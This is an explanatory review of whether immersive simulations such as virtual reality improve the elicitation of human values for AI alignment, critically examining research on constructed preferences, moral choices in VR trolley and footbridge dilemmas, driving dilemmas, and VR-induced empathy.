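# Can immersive simulation of future scenarios improve human value elicitation for AI?

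## What is value elicitation, and why might a simulation help?

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as a survey, a choice between options, an interview or a group deliberation. Economists have long used such procedures to estimate the monetary value of things that have no market price, such as a lower risk of death or a clean river. Researchers and officials now also use them for artificial intelligence, so that AI systems and laws can reflect public values. *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a statement from the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), treats finding out those values as an old problem of collective decision-making with a new difficulty, which is that some questions raised by capable AI have no ready-made answers.

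Many of them also concern situations that nobody has lived through. For example, a survey item might read "AI systems should run most public services", with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A respondent thinks for a few seconds and marks 5. She then puts on a headset and spends twenty minutes in a simulated day in a society that works this way. An AI system renews her passport almost immediately. A tutoring program reports on her child's reading. Another system rejects her application for a larger flat, and she can appeal only to a third system. Afterwards she rereads the item and marks 3.

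It is unclear whether her 5 from before the simulation or her 3 from after it should count. She had a better idea of what the sentence referred to when she answered 3, but she gave the 5 before anyone had influenced her. A designer chose to include a refused application in her simulated day, and she might have answered 6 if the designer had included an approval instead. The choice is hard partly because it is unclear whether she held any settled view for the survey to find.

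### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Her mark on the scale is close to what economists and AI researchers call a preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) define a preference as an ordering of two options. They note that people variously take this to mean being disposed to choose one option, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. A value is the reason behind the ordering. The respondent may rank AI-run offices below human-run ones because she wants a person to hear her case, cares about privacy, or worries about the clerks' jobs.

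The difference matters when a new option appears, such as an AI-run office with a human appeals officer. A developer who knows only her ranking cannot tell what she would think of it, but one who knows that she wants a person to hear her case can make a fair guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people sometimes have no ranking of the options. In their account, a person evaluates the options by each of her values, tries to weigh those evaluations against one another, and then decides, but the weighing can fail. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these two and yet not be indifferent between them, and a survey with a seven-point scale would still have her choose a number.

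Choices also reflect things that have little to do with values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of addiction, where a method that infers preferences from behaviour cannot by itself distinguish a compulsion from something the person cares about.

AI researchers often don't say what they mean by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The 79% figure is uncertain because deciding whether a paper defines "value" takes judgment, and the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time. But the majority is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

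### Answers that people construct while answering

Survey researchers would like their questions to measure views that people already hold. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it an article of faith among students of judgment that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews about two decades of experiments that count against this belief.

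The best known of them took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

On average each bet is worth nine chips (11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9, and 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9). The players first chose one bet, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should not do this, because she should want more money for the one she prefers.

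Slovic argues that the reversals occur because the form of the answer directs attention. A person who has to name a price starts from the sum she could win and adjusts downward, usually too little, while a person who has to choose focuses more on the odds. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic and two colleagues found that the rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners and cinema passes. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for reversals as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections and designed an experiment around them, but still found the reversals.

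Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and one says "they ain't nothing till I call them". If people already hold values before anyone asks about them, then a headset measures the respondent's view of AI-run services more or less accurately. But if values are like the third umpire's pitches, the headset helps produce her view, and so does the survey question.

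Researchers disagree about how far to accept the third umpire's view that preferences are constructed. *Values and preferences* argues that if "constructed" means only that a preference shifts with context, then all preferences are constructed. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson's argument that researchers have overstated the case. He thinks that many of the demonstrations may owe their results to the methods used and to the difficulty of judging anything in absolute terms, and that some preferences are inherent. A moderate position seems right. People don't need to construct a preference for keeping their home over losing it. They construct preferences mostly when a question is unfamiliar, and few survey items are less familiar than "AI systems should run most public services."

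Slovic warns in his review that calling the long shot "overpriced" does not mean that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake. The word only describes how the two answers differ. Similarly, if someone answers 5 on paper and 3 after using the headset, the difference alone doesn't show which answer is the true preference. Slovic also reports that a few experimenters eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some reason to hope that practice with consequences makes people's answers more consistent. A simulation can offer practice, though its penalties are usually not real.

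### What a simulation might repair

An immersive simulation is a presentation that surrounds or involves the person, such as virtual reality, live role-play or a conversation with an AI-generated character. Its advocates hope that it will repair three faults of questions put in text:

- People predict their own future feelings poorly, as Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, point out, even when they try to picture situations they know well.
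- What people say they would choose or pay differs from what they do when the choice is real; psychologists call this hypothetical bias, and it belongs to the wider gap between attitudes and behaviour that Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes.
- Stated values often barely rise when the amount of the good at stake rises many times over, which is known as scope insensitivity.

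Rahwan and colleagues also note that a short text leaves out most of the situation, so each reader fills in the rest, sometimes from science fiction. Two respondents who give the same rating may therefore have imagined different situations.

Researchers can present a future scenario in many ways, which Rahwan and colleagues order by fidelity. Plain text ranks lowest, as in a survey that asked which risk of nanotechnology it is most important to avoid. The options included tiny surveillance devices and runaway self-replicating robots. Pictures come next, as in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that illustrated crashes of self-driving cars and collected over 40 million decisions about whom to spare. Video adds sound and movement. Mock apps put an imagined technology inside a familiar object. For example, two researchers gave participants a phone app that supposedly passed on the recommendations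 of an AI master chocolatier. Virtual reality (VR), a computer-generated environment that a person experiences from within, usually through a headset, lets participants face the self-driving car's dilemma as if they were on the road. Staged situations with real objects, such as a robot boss whose decisions hidden experimenters controlled, rank above VR, as do purpose-built habitats where crews live through a mock Mars mission.

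It is not obvious where AI-generated characters belong on this ladder. Researchers once needed a hidden person to type an intelligent machine's replies, a method called the Wizard of Oz technique. A language model can now play a clerk, tutor or neighbour without that help, using text on an ordinary phone.

The more realistic a simulation is, the more its designer has to decide. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios of future technology, usually in text form, and found that gathering people's needs and values was one of five main purposes. It repeats a warning from earlier work that scenarios are always selective and political. This is true even of a one-sentence scenario, but the designer of an immersive simulation must also decide details such as how long a queue is or whether the voice refusing someone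 a flat sounds sorry. Rahwan and colleagues leave open when a simple text is enough, and they worry that elaborate simulations may nudge participants towards the experimenters' own vision of the future.

### Immersion, presence, vividness and interactivity

A ranking by fidelity lumps together several properties, and a simulation can have one of them without the others.

Immersion is most usefully defined as how far the equipment replaces the sights and sounds of the real room with those of the simulated one. Presence is a person's feeling of being in the simulated place. The review *Immersive Virtual Reality for Health Promotion and Primary Prevention in Psychology* points out that books and films can produce presence too, and that immersive equipment encourages it without guaranteeing it. So a reader absorbed in a well-written story about the AI-run housing office may feel more present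 there than someone in an expensive headset who keeps noticing its weight. But usage varies. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, describe immersion as a psychological reaction, so it is worth checking whether a report of "high immersion" describes the hardware or the participants.

*The Use of Virtual Reality Alone Does Not Promote Training Performance* reports that VR by itself did not improve performance after training, whereas a sense of presence did. Although the study was about training rather than value elicitation, its result is a reason to measure presence instead of assuming that a headset produces it.

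The VR researcher Mel Slater divides presence into two parts, according to *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality*. Place illusion is the feeling of being there. Plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events are really happening, and it depends on whether the scenario is credible. A visitor to a beautifully rendered housing office would feel they were there, but if the clerk kept repeating the same three lines, they wouldn't feel that the events were really happening. Plausibility seems more important for questions about how a society should work.

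Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a presentation is. Steuer (1992), in *Defining Virtual Reality*, uses the word more narrowly for sensory richness, meaning how many senses a medium reaches and how finely it renders each. He defines interactivity as the extent to which users can change the form and content of the environment in real time, and he charts dozens of media on these two axes. Giant-screen film ranks high on vividness and low on interactivity, since the audience can change nothing. Text-based multi-user games, in which players type their way through a shared world, rank low on vividness and high on interactivity. A typed conversation with an AI-generated housing clerk, whom the respondent could question about the refusal, would sit near those games. A documentary about the AI-run society, which would show her faces and corridors, would sit near the film.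 The conversation and the documentary might well affect her answer through different mechanisms.

Steuer also raises the possibility that intense sensory input from a medium could leave people with little attention for thinking about what it shows.

### Three claims to keep apart

The simplest claim is that simulation changes answers, which researchers can test by asking people the same question after a text and after a simulation. In one small experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 70% of participants in VR pushed a virtual man off a footbridge to save a larger group, while 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. In a pair of driving studies, though, neither the headset nor the realistic scenery made much difference. The footbridge result also needs careful interpretation, because the people in VR were acting while those filling in the survey were judging an action.

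A stronger claim is that simulation makes answers more accurate or more considered. Comparing the two sets of answers cannot establish this, for the reason Slovic gives about prices and choices, so the researcher needs a standard outside both. Accuracy has to be checked against something such as what people later do when the choice is real, or how they feel once they live with the result. Nobody has those data yet for a society where AI runs public services. Researchers can judge how considered an answer is by whether the person understood the facts, thought about more than one side, and stands by the answer a month later. If people construct many of their preferences on the spot, how considered an answer is may be the only standard available for the most unfamiliar questions.

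The most ambitious claim is that simulation makes answers a better guide for AI. Even a considered answer can be a poor guide. The respondent's answer of 3 concerns one day in one imagined city, while a government that hands its offices to AI systems will run those systems for years and for everybody. Li notes that preferences can be fleeting and tend to concern the individual, whereas the system has to serve a group. The future society may also look nothing like the simulated one.

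A simulation could help a developer even if it changed no one's rating. Suppose the respondent had marked 5 again after her simulated day, but could now say that she would accept nearly all of it so long as a person heard her appeal. The developer would then know much more about what to build.

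## Do people make different moral choices in virtual reality than on paper?

Moral psychologists have used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm one person to save several, to test whether simulation changes people's answers. The two best known come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander stands on a bridge next to a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

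Psychologists call the choice to harm the one person utilitarian and the choice to refuse deontological, after the moral theories that would recommend each. The labels describe what someone chose, not why, so a person who pushes the man because she panicked has still made a utilitarian choice.

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the different answers with a dual-process account. The thought of shoving a man to his death sets off a quick, negative emotional reaction that leads most people to refuse. The thought of pulling a lever sets off a much weaker reaction, so people can use slower, more controlled reasoning and decide by counting lives. If Greene is right, people should make fewer utilitarian choices whenever the harm provokes more emotion, as seems likely when a headset puts the man within arm's reach.

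The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different pair of processes, both involving emotion. One attaches a value to the action itself, so pushing someone feels bad even when it would do good, because pushing people usually ends badly. The other attaches a value to the expected outcome. If he is right, the effect of VR depends on whether it draws more attention to the shove or to the five deaths.

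### The footbridge in a headset

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) put the footbridge dilemma into immersive VR. The first study had 40 participants, 35 of them women, from a university psychology department. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to use the headset. Each stood on a virtual bridge with a large man in front of them. After half a minute a voice announced that a train was coming, and 25 seconds later it told them they could save the people on the track by pushing him. They then had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. The other 20 read the dilemma on a screen, mixed in with nine others, and said whether it was morally acceptable to push him and whether they would do it.

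In VR, 14 of the 20 participants (70%) pushed the man. Of the 20 who read the text, four (20%) called pushing acceptable and two (10%) said they would do it.

Francis and colleagues report the gap between 70% and 20% as an odds ratio of 9.33. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 for pushing in VR and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for calling it acceptable, and dividing 2.33 by 0.25 gives 9.33. People in VR were 3.5 times as likely to choose the utilitarian option (70% against 20%), not nine times. With groups of 20, a few different choices would also change the odds ratio a lot. It would have fallen to 3.5 if two fewer people had pushed and two more had called it acceptable.

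The gap is probably not a fluke, because a second study with 60 members of the public found it again. In VR, 63.3% pushed, while 10% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. That study was also flawed, because the VR group happened to score higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, despite random assignment. But the scores didn't predict who pushed, so they probably don't explain the result.

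### Smaller gaps in other experiments

Three other comparisons point in the same direction with much smaller gaps. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) showed dilemmas like the trolley case in 3D on an ordinary monitor, not in a headset. Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021) reused the footbridge design in *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*. In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) put five versions of the trolley dilemma into a headset, with a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man alone on the side track.

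| Study | Participants | Dilemma | Utilitarian answers in text | Utilitarian choices in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, study 1 | 40, separate groups | Footbridge | 20% (acceptable), 10% (would do it) | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, study 2 | 60, separate groups | Footbridge | 10% (acceptable), 10% (would do it) | 63.3% |
| Patil and colleagues | 40, everyone did both | Trolley type | 76% | 95% (desktop 3D) |
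| Terbeck and colleagues | 107, separate groups | Footbridge | 29.8% (acceptable) | 43.3% |
| Niforatos and colleagues | 30, everyone did both | Trolley, five versions | 76.7% | 82% |

The order of the text and the simulation affected people's choices in the Patil study. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, some people who had rejected the sacrifice in the text switched to the utilitarian option in the simulation, while those who started with the simulation tended to stick with their choices when they later read the text. So this design partly measures people's wish to be consistent, and anyone who questions the same respondents before and after a simulation should expect the same effect.

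The gap in the Terbeck study could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in six if the format made no difference. The participants also chose for themselves whether to sign up for a VR session or a questionnaire, and people who volunteer for VR may differ from people who don't. (Pucci and Gagliardi give the text figure as 30.8%, but 70.2% of the readers called pushing unacceptable, which leaves 29.8%.)

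Niforatos and colleagues found a statistically significant but tiny difference. Thirty people made five decisions in each format, and they pulled the lever 123 times in VR and 115 times on paper. The reported test statistic implies that only twelve decisions changed between formats, ten towards pulling the lever and two away from it. The test also treats each person's five decisions as if they came from five people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers tested three of the five versions separately and found no significant difference in any. The victim's identity mattered far more than the format. When a child stood on the side track, 50% pulled the lever in VR and 40% on paper, compared with at least 80% for every adult in either format.

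The evidence that people make more utilitarian choices in VR than in text is weaker than Pucci and Gagliardi suggest. After reviewing 29 papers, they conclude that existing research generally shows a consistent trend in that direction, but four of the six studies they cite for it had no text condition to compare with. One of those four, by Navarrete and colleagues, is among the largest in the review, with 293 participants. About 90% of them made the utilitarian choice in a VR trolley dilemma, which is roughly what earlier surveys had found. Because that share was already so high on paper, VR could not have raised it much.

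The footbridge studies provide better evidence. In every comparison for which the review gives separate figures, more people pushed in VR than endorsed pushing in text. But the gap ranges from 13 percentage points to more than 60, and the largest gaps come from an experiment that divided 48 people into three groups by how much alcohol they drank. The share of people who endorsed pushing in text ranges from 6% to 41%, although the dilemma was essentially the same. So we can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect for this dilemma, but not its size. Several of these experiments also copied or adapted Francis and colleagues' design, so they would share any flaw in it.

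### When the method hardly mattered

Driving dilemmas give a different result. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, had participants steer a car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and choose which to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes, and in the first study also animals. VR experiments usually change several things together, and the researchers varied three of them:

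- the level of abstraction, with either a realistic road seen from the driver's seat or words and simple markers on a grey background;
- the equipment, with either a headset or an ordinary monitor;
- the time limit, with either about four seconds to choose or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

The first study had 85 participants and varied both abstraction and equipment. Each person made 20 choices on the realistic road and 20 with words, using either the headset or the monitor throughout. The second study had 93 participants, all in headsets, and varied abstraction and the time limit.

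Who the victims were mattered much more than how they were presented. Across the conditions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. Using a headset instead of a monitor had no clear effect on these preferences. The realistic road had one clear effect, and only in the second study, where participants gave elderly people more weight when they saw them than when they read the word "elderly". Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word alone may reduce a person to their age, or that the virtual elderly people may simply have looked like younger adults.

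The very short time limit weakened the age preferences, possibly because people pressed the wrong button, misjudged someone's age, or had no time to weigh the choice. Four seconds seemed to be enough, since participants made most of their choices within about that time even when there was no limit.

In the first study, participants in headsets had about four seconds to choose, while those at monitors had as long as they liked, so the comparison mixes the effect of the headset with the effect of the time limit. The estimates of how the equipment affected age preferences were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

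A more important limit is that each lane held at most one victim. Participants could never sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one, so the experiment can't show whether VR makes people more utilitarian in the sense tested by the footbridge dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that classic dilemmas make people choose between following a rule against killing and saving more lives, while traffic dilemmas usually don't. The person on the footbridge can also avoid killing anyone by doing nothing, which is impossible for a driver whose car will hit someone either way.

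Unlike the footbridge studies, the driving study changed the format but kept the task the same. People who saw words on a grey background chose a lane, just as those who saw a road did. Nobody asked them whether steering left was morally acceptable. With the task unchanged, the format made little difference to their choices.

### What "VR against text" bundles together

In the footbridge experiments, the people who wore a headset and the people who read the dilemma differed in many ways besides the medium. The differences below come from the Francis experiments.

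- Readers judge whether pushing is acceptable, while people in VR push or don't. Someone can think an act wrong and do it anyway. Francis and colleagues also asked readers "would you do it?", and the gap didn't shrink. But the answer to that question is a prediction about oneself, and people may predict badly.
- The text told readers both that the stranger would die and that the five workmen would live. The voice in the headset spoke of saving the people and derailing the trolley, and left the man's death unsaid. It also told participants that if they were going to push him they should do it now, though it added that the choice was theirs.
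- People in VR had practised. Before the dilemma they completed a control task in which they had to push a virtual object when they heard a tone.
- Both groups had ten seconds to respond, but people in VR had already spent nearly a minute on the bridge, while readers went at their own pace.
- People in VR saw the workers and could hear them shout for help. The shouting probably didn't matter much, because in the first study only one of the 14 people who pushed did so after it began.
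- People in VR moved a joystick, and readers pressed a key.
- Everyone in a headset knows that nobody will die. Readers know it too, but they answer a question about a situation in which somebody would.

Researchers have tested the effect of the physical action most thoroughly, and it doesn't seem to change people's choices. Francis and colleagues had 40 more people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or keys, and the answers didn't differ. In a later VR experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 53% sacrificed the person on the bridge when they had to make a pushing movement and 55% when they made a gesture instead. In one experiment in *Simulating Moral Actions*, a follow-up on the role of physical force, the action felt like pushing a body, and 56% of the 25 participants pushed, a slightly lower rate than with an ordinary joystick.

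The prompt and the practice task could each also raise the number of people who push. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that the spoken instructions may have drawn attention to saving people, but argue that seeing the man makes it obvious enough that he would die. They may be right, but an experimenter could easily test this by having the voice read out the same sentences as the text.

The critics Pucci and Gagliardi discuss add that the scene gives participants no reason for being on the bridge, and that the idea of pushing comes from a disembodied voice rather than the participant's own moral reasoning. A participant who has put on a headset and picked up a joystick might also feel that she is supposed to do something with it.

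### Why might more people push?

Patil and colleagues, and later Francis and colleagues, favour an explanation based on Cushman's account, in which the bad outcome weighs more than the bad act in VR because participants see the people who will die if they do nothing. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When Terbeck and colleagues interviewed participants after the choice, those who had been in VR more often explained their decision by what would happen to the people in the scene. Those who had read the dilemma more often mentioned abstract principles and consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law.

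But people in VR also see the large man, who is much closer than the workers, and this could make them less willing to push him. Cushman's account gives another reason to expect fewer people to push in VR, since making a pushing movement should trigger the aversion to pushing more strongly than reading about it does.

Direct tests have mostly gone against the explanation. In the later experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi review, varying how conspicuous the workers' deaths were didn't shift participants' choices as predicted. In one experiment in *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants couldn't see the victims, and 54% still made the utilitarian choice in the simulation, compared with 41% in text. That gap is smaller than the ones Francis and colleagues had found, so seeing the victims may widen it. But the experiment also differed in other ways, including its use of a robotic device to simulate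 the physical action.

Arousal is another possible explanation, but the results conflict. Greene's account predicts that more aroused people will make fewer utilitarian choices. Navarrete and colleagues found this in their VR trolley dilemma, but Patil and colleagues found the opposite. In the Francis experiments, heart rates rose by about five beats a minute during the VR dilemma and fell during the VR control task, so the moral content had some physical effect. But the size of the rise didn't predict who pushed. In *You can't judge me!*, an experiment in which 62 people read dilemmas, higher skin conductance just before the judgment was associated with more utilitarian choices when the harm was direct, but was unrelated to choices when it was indirect.

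Some of this conflict probably comes from measurement. Francis and colleagues took the second heart-rate reading after participants had watched somebody die, so it reflects both the stress of deciding and the shock of the result. Other researchers measured skin conductance and used different dilemmas. These findings are also correlations between people, and people whose hearts race on the bridge may differ in many other ways from people whose hearts don't. The findings don't yet give good grounds for saying that VR produces more utilitarian choices by making people either more or less emotional.

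People may instead push in VR because they don't believe the stakes are real. If so, they should also do more harm in VR when it doesn't save lives. Niforatos and colleagues have some relevant evidence from a second dilemma, in which 30 other participants interrogated a man who had hidden bombs in public places. Participants chose physical torture 2.1% of the time on paper and 7.5% in VR, and a mixture of methods 0.8% of the time on paper and 8.8% in VR. Nobody chose the mixture for the bomber's innocent wife on paper, but 13.3% did in VR. Torture might reveal where the bombs are, so these choices could reflect utilitarian reasoning. Participants might also have made them because VR felt like a game and put the instruments in front of them.

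Francis and colleagues reject the gaming explanation because people who played more video games were no more likely to push. This is weak evidence, since someone who has never played a game also knows that the man on the bridge isn't real. The rise in heart rate is somewhat better evidence that participants took the scene seriously, though films raise heart rates too.

Disbelief in the stakes can't fully explain the difference, because an answer on paper has no stakes either. People may choose differently on paper because a written answer reflects on them. Francis and colleagues cite research in which people trusted those with non-utilitarian views more, so a reader has a reason to say she wouldn't push. In a headset, she may feel that she is acting in a scene rather than describing herself. This explanation would fit the readers' concern with consequences for themselves, but none of these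 experiments tested it.

### Is it action, or just a different question?

Francis and colleagues conclude that moral action may be distinct from moral judgment. Their experiments can't establish this, because the participants who acted all did so in VR, while those who judged all did so after reading a text. A researcher would need four groups to separate the effect of acting from the effect of VR: people who judge after reading, people who act in response to a text, people who act in VR, and people who watch the VR scene and then say whether pushing is acceptable. Terbeck and colleagues propose the last of these for future work. Even a clear difference between judgment and action would apply only to simulated action. Navarrete and colleagues say that acts in VR are not identical to acts outside the laboratory, where killing someone has legal and physical consequences.

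The Terbeck interviews suggest that a push may not reflect a person's considered view. Of the 26 people who pushed in VR, seven thought afterwards that they had made the wrong choice, compared with one of the 34 who did nothing. Some people in VR also put their choice down to error or impulse, but nobody who read the dilemma on paper did. A developer who recorded only the pushes would have counted seven people as endorsing a choice they rejected minutes later.

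In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked professional ethicists to rate how acceptable a driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10, after either reading a short story or watching it as a computer-generated video on an ordinary screen. The stories were about everyday traffic, such as a parent rushing a child to school and meeting a yellow light. The researchers varied whether the driver was caring or cruel, whether they obeyed the traffic rule, and whether the trip ended safely or in a minor collision. These three factors follow a model in which people judge the agent, the deed and the consequences separately and then combine those judgments. The analysis covered 457 of the original 796 participants, because the researchers excluded the rest, mostly for incomplete or careless answers.

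The format changed the judgments a great deal. A caring driver scored 1.06 points higher than a cruel one in text and 3.72 points higher in video. A safe arrival scored 1.97 points higher than a collision in text but only 0.13 points higher in video, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Obeying the rule lowered the score by 1.37 points in text and raised it by 1.66 in video. The researchers can't fully explain that reversal, and an earlier study with the same texts and similar participants didn't find it, so it may not replicate.

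The video turned the ethicists' attention away from outcomes and towards the driver's character, which is evidence against the idea that showing people a scene generally makes them focus on outcomes. The stakes were low and the ethicists were judging someone else, so people may respond differently to the footbridge dilemma. Cecchini and colleagues also ran an immersive version, in which 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, but there was no text group, so we can't tell what the immersion added.

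Cecchini and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. Both stories they used with the ethicists opened with a striking scene that established the driver's character. The cruel versions showed an abusive parent and a man being violent to a stray dog. The collisions came later and hurt nobody badly. If the designers had animated a gentle opening and a terrible crash, the same ethicists might have seemed to care mostly about consequences.

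## Does virtual reality increase empathy, and does the effect last?

To answer many questions about AI, people have to weigh what happens to somebody else. A respondent who owns her home may have little idea what it is like to depend on an AI-run housing office, and she might answer better if a simulation helped her feel or understand what its applicants go through. In a 2015 TED talk, the filmmaker Chris Milk called virtual reality "the ultimate empathy machine". According to the journalist Barbara Speed, his company worked with the United Nations on a series of short VR documentaries. The first, *Clouds Over Sidra*, is about a 12-year-old Syrian refugee living in Jordan.

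Emotional empathy means sharing another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy means understanding what they feel and think. If a simulation helps the respondent understand the applicants better, she has learned something relevant to the question. If it only makes her share their sadness, she may give their interests more weight without knowing more about them. Whether that improves her answer depends on whether she gave their interests too little weight before.

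VR might produce empathy by letting people witness someone's situation, as *Clouds Over Sidra* does when the viewer moves through the girl's home. It might also do so through embodiment, in which people experience a virtual body as their own. *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works. A person in a headset looks down and sees a virtual body in place of her own. Sensors track her movements, so the virtual arm rises when she raises her arm, and she can watch herself in a virtual mirror. This usually makes the body feel like hers, even if it has a different age or skin colour.

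Embodiment shows people how they would feel in someone else's place, which may not be how that person feels. *Disrupting the "empathy machine"*, a critical review, notes that imagining another person's situation leads to empathy and an altruistic wish to help, while imagining oneself in that situation can also cause personal distress and a more self-interested wish to help.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

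Meta-analyses of the many small studies of VR and empathy have reached different conclusions about what VR improves. In *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021) combined 43 studies with 5,644 participants and found that VR helped people feel for others but not understand them better. They suggest that an emotional scene can arouse compassion automatically, while understanding someone takes effort. VR increased empathy no more than reading about people and imagining their experiences did, and expensive interactive systems were no more effective than cardboard headsets.

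*Virtual reality as a medium to elicit empathy* (Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the reverse in seven articles with 335 participants. Scores for perspective-taking, a part of cognitive empathy, rose by 0.51 standard deviations after VR. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person scored higher afterwards than about 70% of people had before. Empathy rose by only 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.79, so there may have been no gain.

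A page proof of the article by Ventura and colleagues gives a different figure for empathy, 0.44, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.81, which would be a statistically significant gain. The published abstract gives 0.21. The published figure is the one to use because the proof still includes the publisher's queries to the authors, although the abstract contains no explanation for the change.

Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 111 papers and also found more support for an effect on cognitive empathy than on emotional empathy. Emotional empathy rose after VR and then returned to its original level, while cognitive empathy stayed higher. VR outperformed ordinary 2D video only on cognitive empathy.

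The reviews disagree partly because they drew on largely different studies. Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, compared six earlier meta-analyses, including these three. Together, the six included 110 distinct journal articles, or 147 counting repeats.

The studies also used different kinds of VR. In *Roundtable*, Ventura and Martingano (2023) examine the conflict between their two meta-analyses. They conclude that evocative storytelling, even on cheap equipment, is most likely to raise emotional empathy, while embodiment that encourages perspective-taking improves cognitive empathy. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because only two of the seven articles in Ventura's meta-analysis used embodiment, and Lee and colleagues found that the point of view from which people saw a scene made no significant difference.

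The comparisons differ too. Only one of Ventura's seven articles had a control group, so the figures mostly compare people before and after the session. Such a comparison can't show whether a change came from the headset, from a sad story that would have the same effect in any medium, or from participants guessing what the researchers hope to find. The comparisons with reading and 2D video are more useful here, because researchers who don't use VR to ask people about their values will use text or video instead.

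Canet and Marin-Garcia also selected and pooled 85 studies, all of which used headsets to show participants people from groups at risk of exclusion or stigma. They found a small-to-moderate effect on a mixture of empathy, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger for emotional empathy than for cognitive empathy, which seemed to need longer and more embodied experiences. They used only measurements taken straight after the session, so their results don't show whether the effects last.

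It is fairly safe to conclude that VR makes people feel more for whoever it shows, at least for a while. It is much less clear that VR helps them understand that person, partly because the questionnaires measure understanding poorly. A common one, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, asks people to rate themselves, for example on whether they find it hard to see things from someone else's point of view. Someone could rate herself highly and still be wrong about what homeless people want. A better test would ask homeless people about their own lives and then check how well participants predict the answers.

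### Eight weeks after a simulated eviction

*Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer than most studies have. In the first experiment, 117 participants spent about 15 minutes going through a story about becoming homeless, either in a VR headset or by reading it and imagining that it was happening to them. In the story, they lose their job and flat, live in a car until the police impound it, and ride a night bus for shelter. Readers imagined how hard it would be to find a toothbrush in the car, while people in VR had to look around and find it.

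Immediately afterwards, the VR group reported more empathy than the readers, averaging 5.29 against 4.80 on a seven-point scale. Eight weeks later, the gap had grown slightly from 0.49 to 0.56 points (4.99 against 4.43), although Herrera and colleagues say it had gone away. Their analysis tested whether the two groups' scores changed at different rates, but the scores would also change at the same rate if the gap persisted.

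The second study gives a better reason to doubt the advantage. Among its 439 participants, those in VR reported no more empathy than readers, even immediately after the session. It also added a group who went through the same simulation on a desktop screen and a group who read facts and statistics about local homelessness. All participants could then sign what they thought was a real petition for affordable housing, after a reminder that the measure would raise their taxes.

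| Group in the second study | Self-reported empathy (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Read facts and statistics | 4.79 | 75% |
| Read the story and imagined it | 5.31 | 63% |
| Desktop simulation | 5.21 | 66% |
| VR | 5.16 | 85% |

More people signed after VR than after the story or the desktop version, and the first study found a similar gap (82% against 61%). But empathy doesn't seem to explain the signatures. The people who read statistics felt the least empathy, yet they signed more often than those who imagined being homeless, and the gap between the statistics and VR groups could be due to chance. If the aim is to find out whether people would support a housing policy once they understand the problem, it isn't clear that VR works any better than giving them the facts to read.

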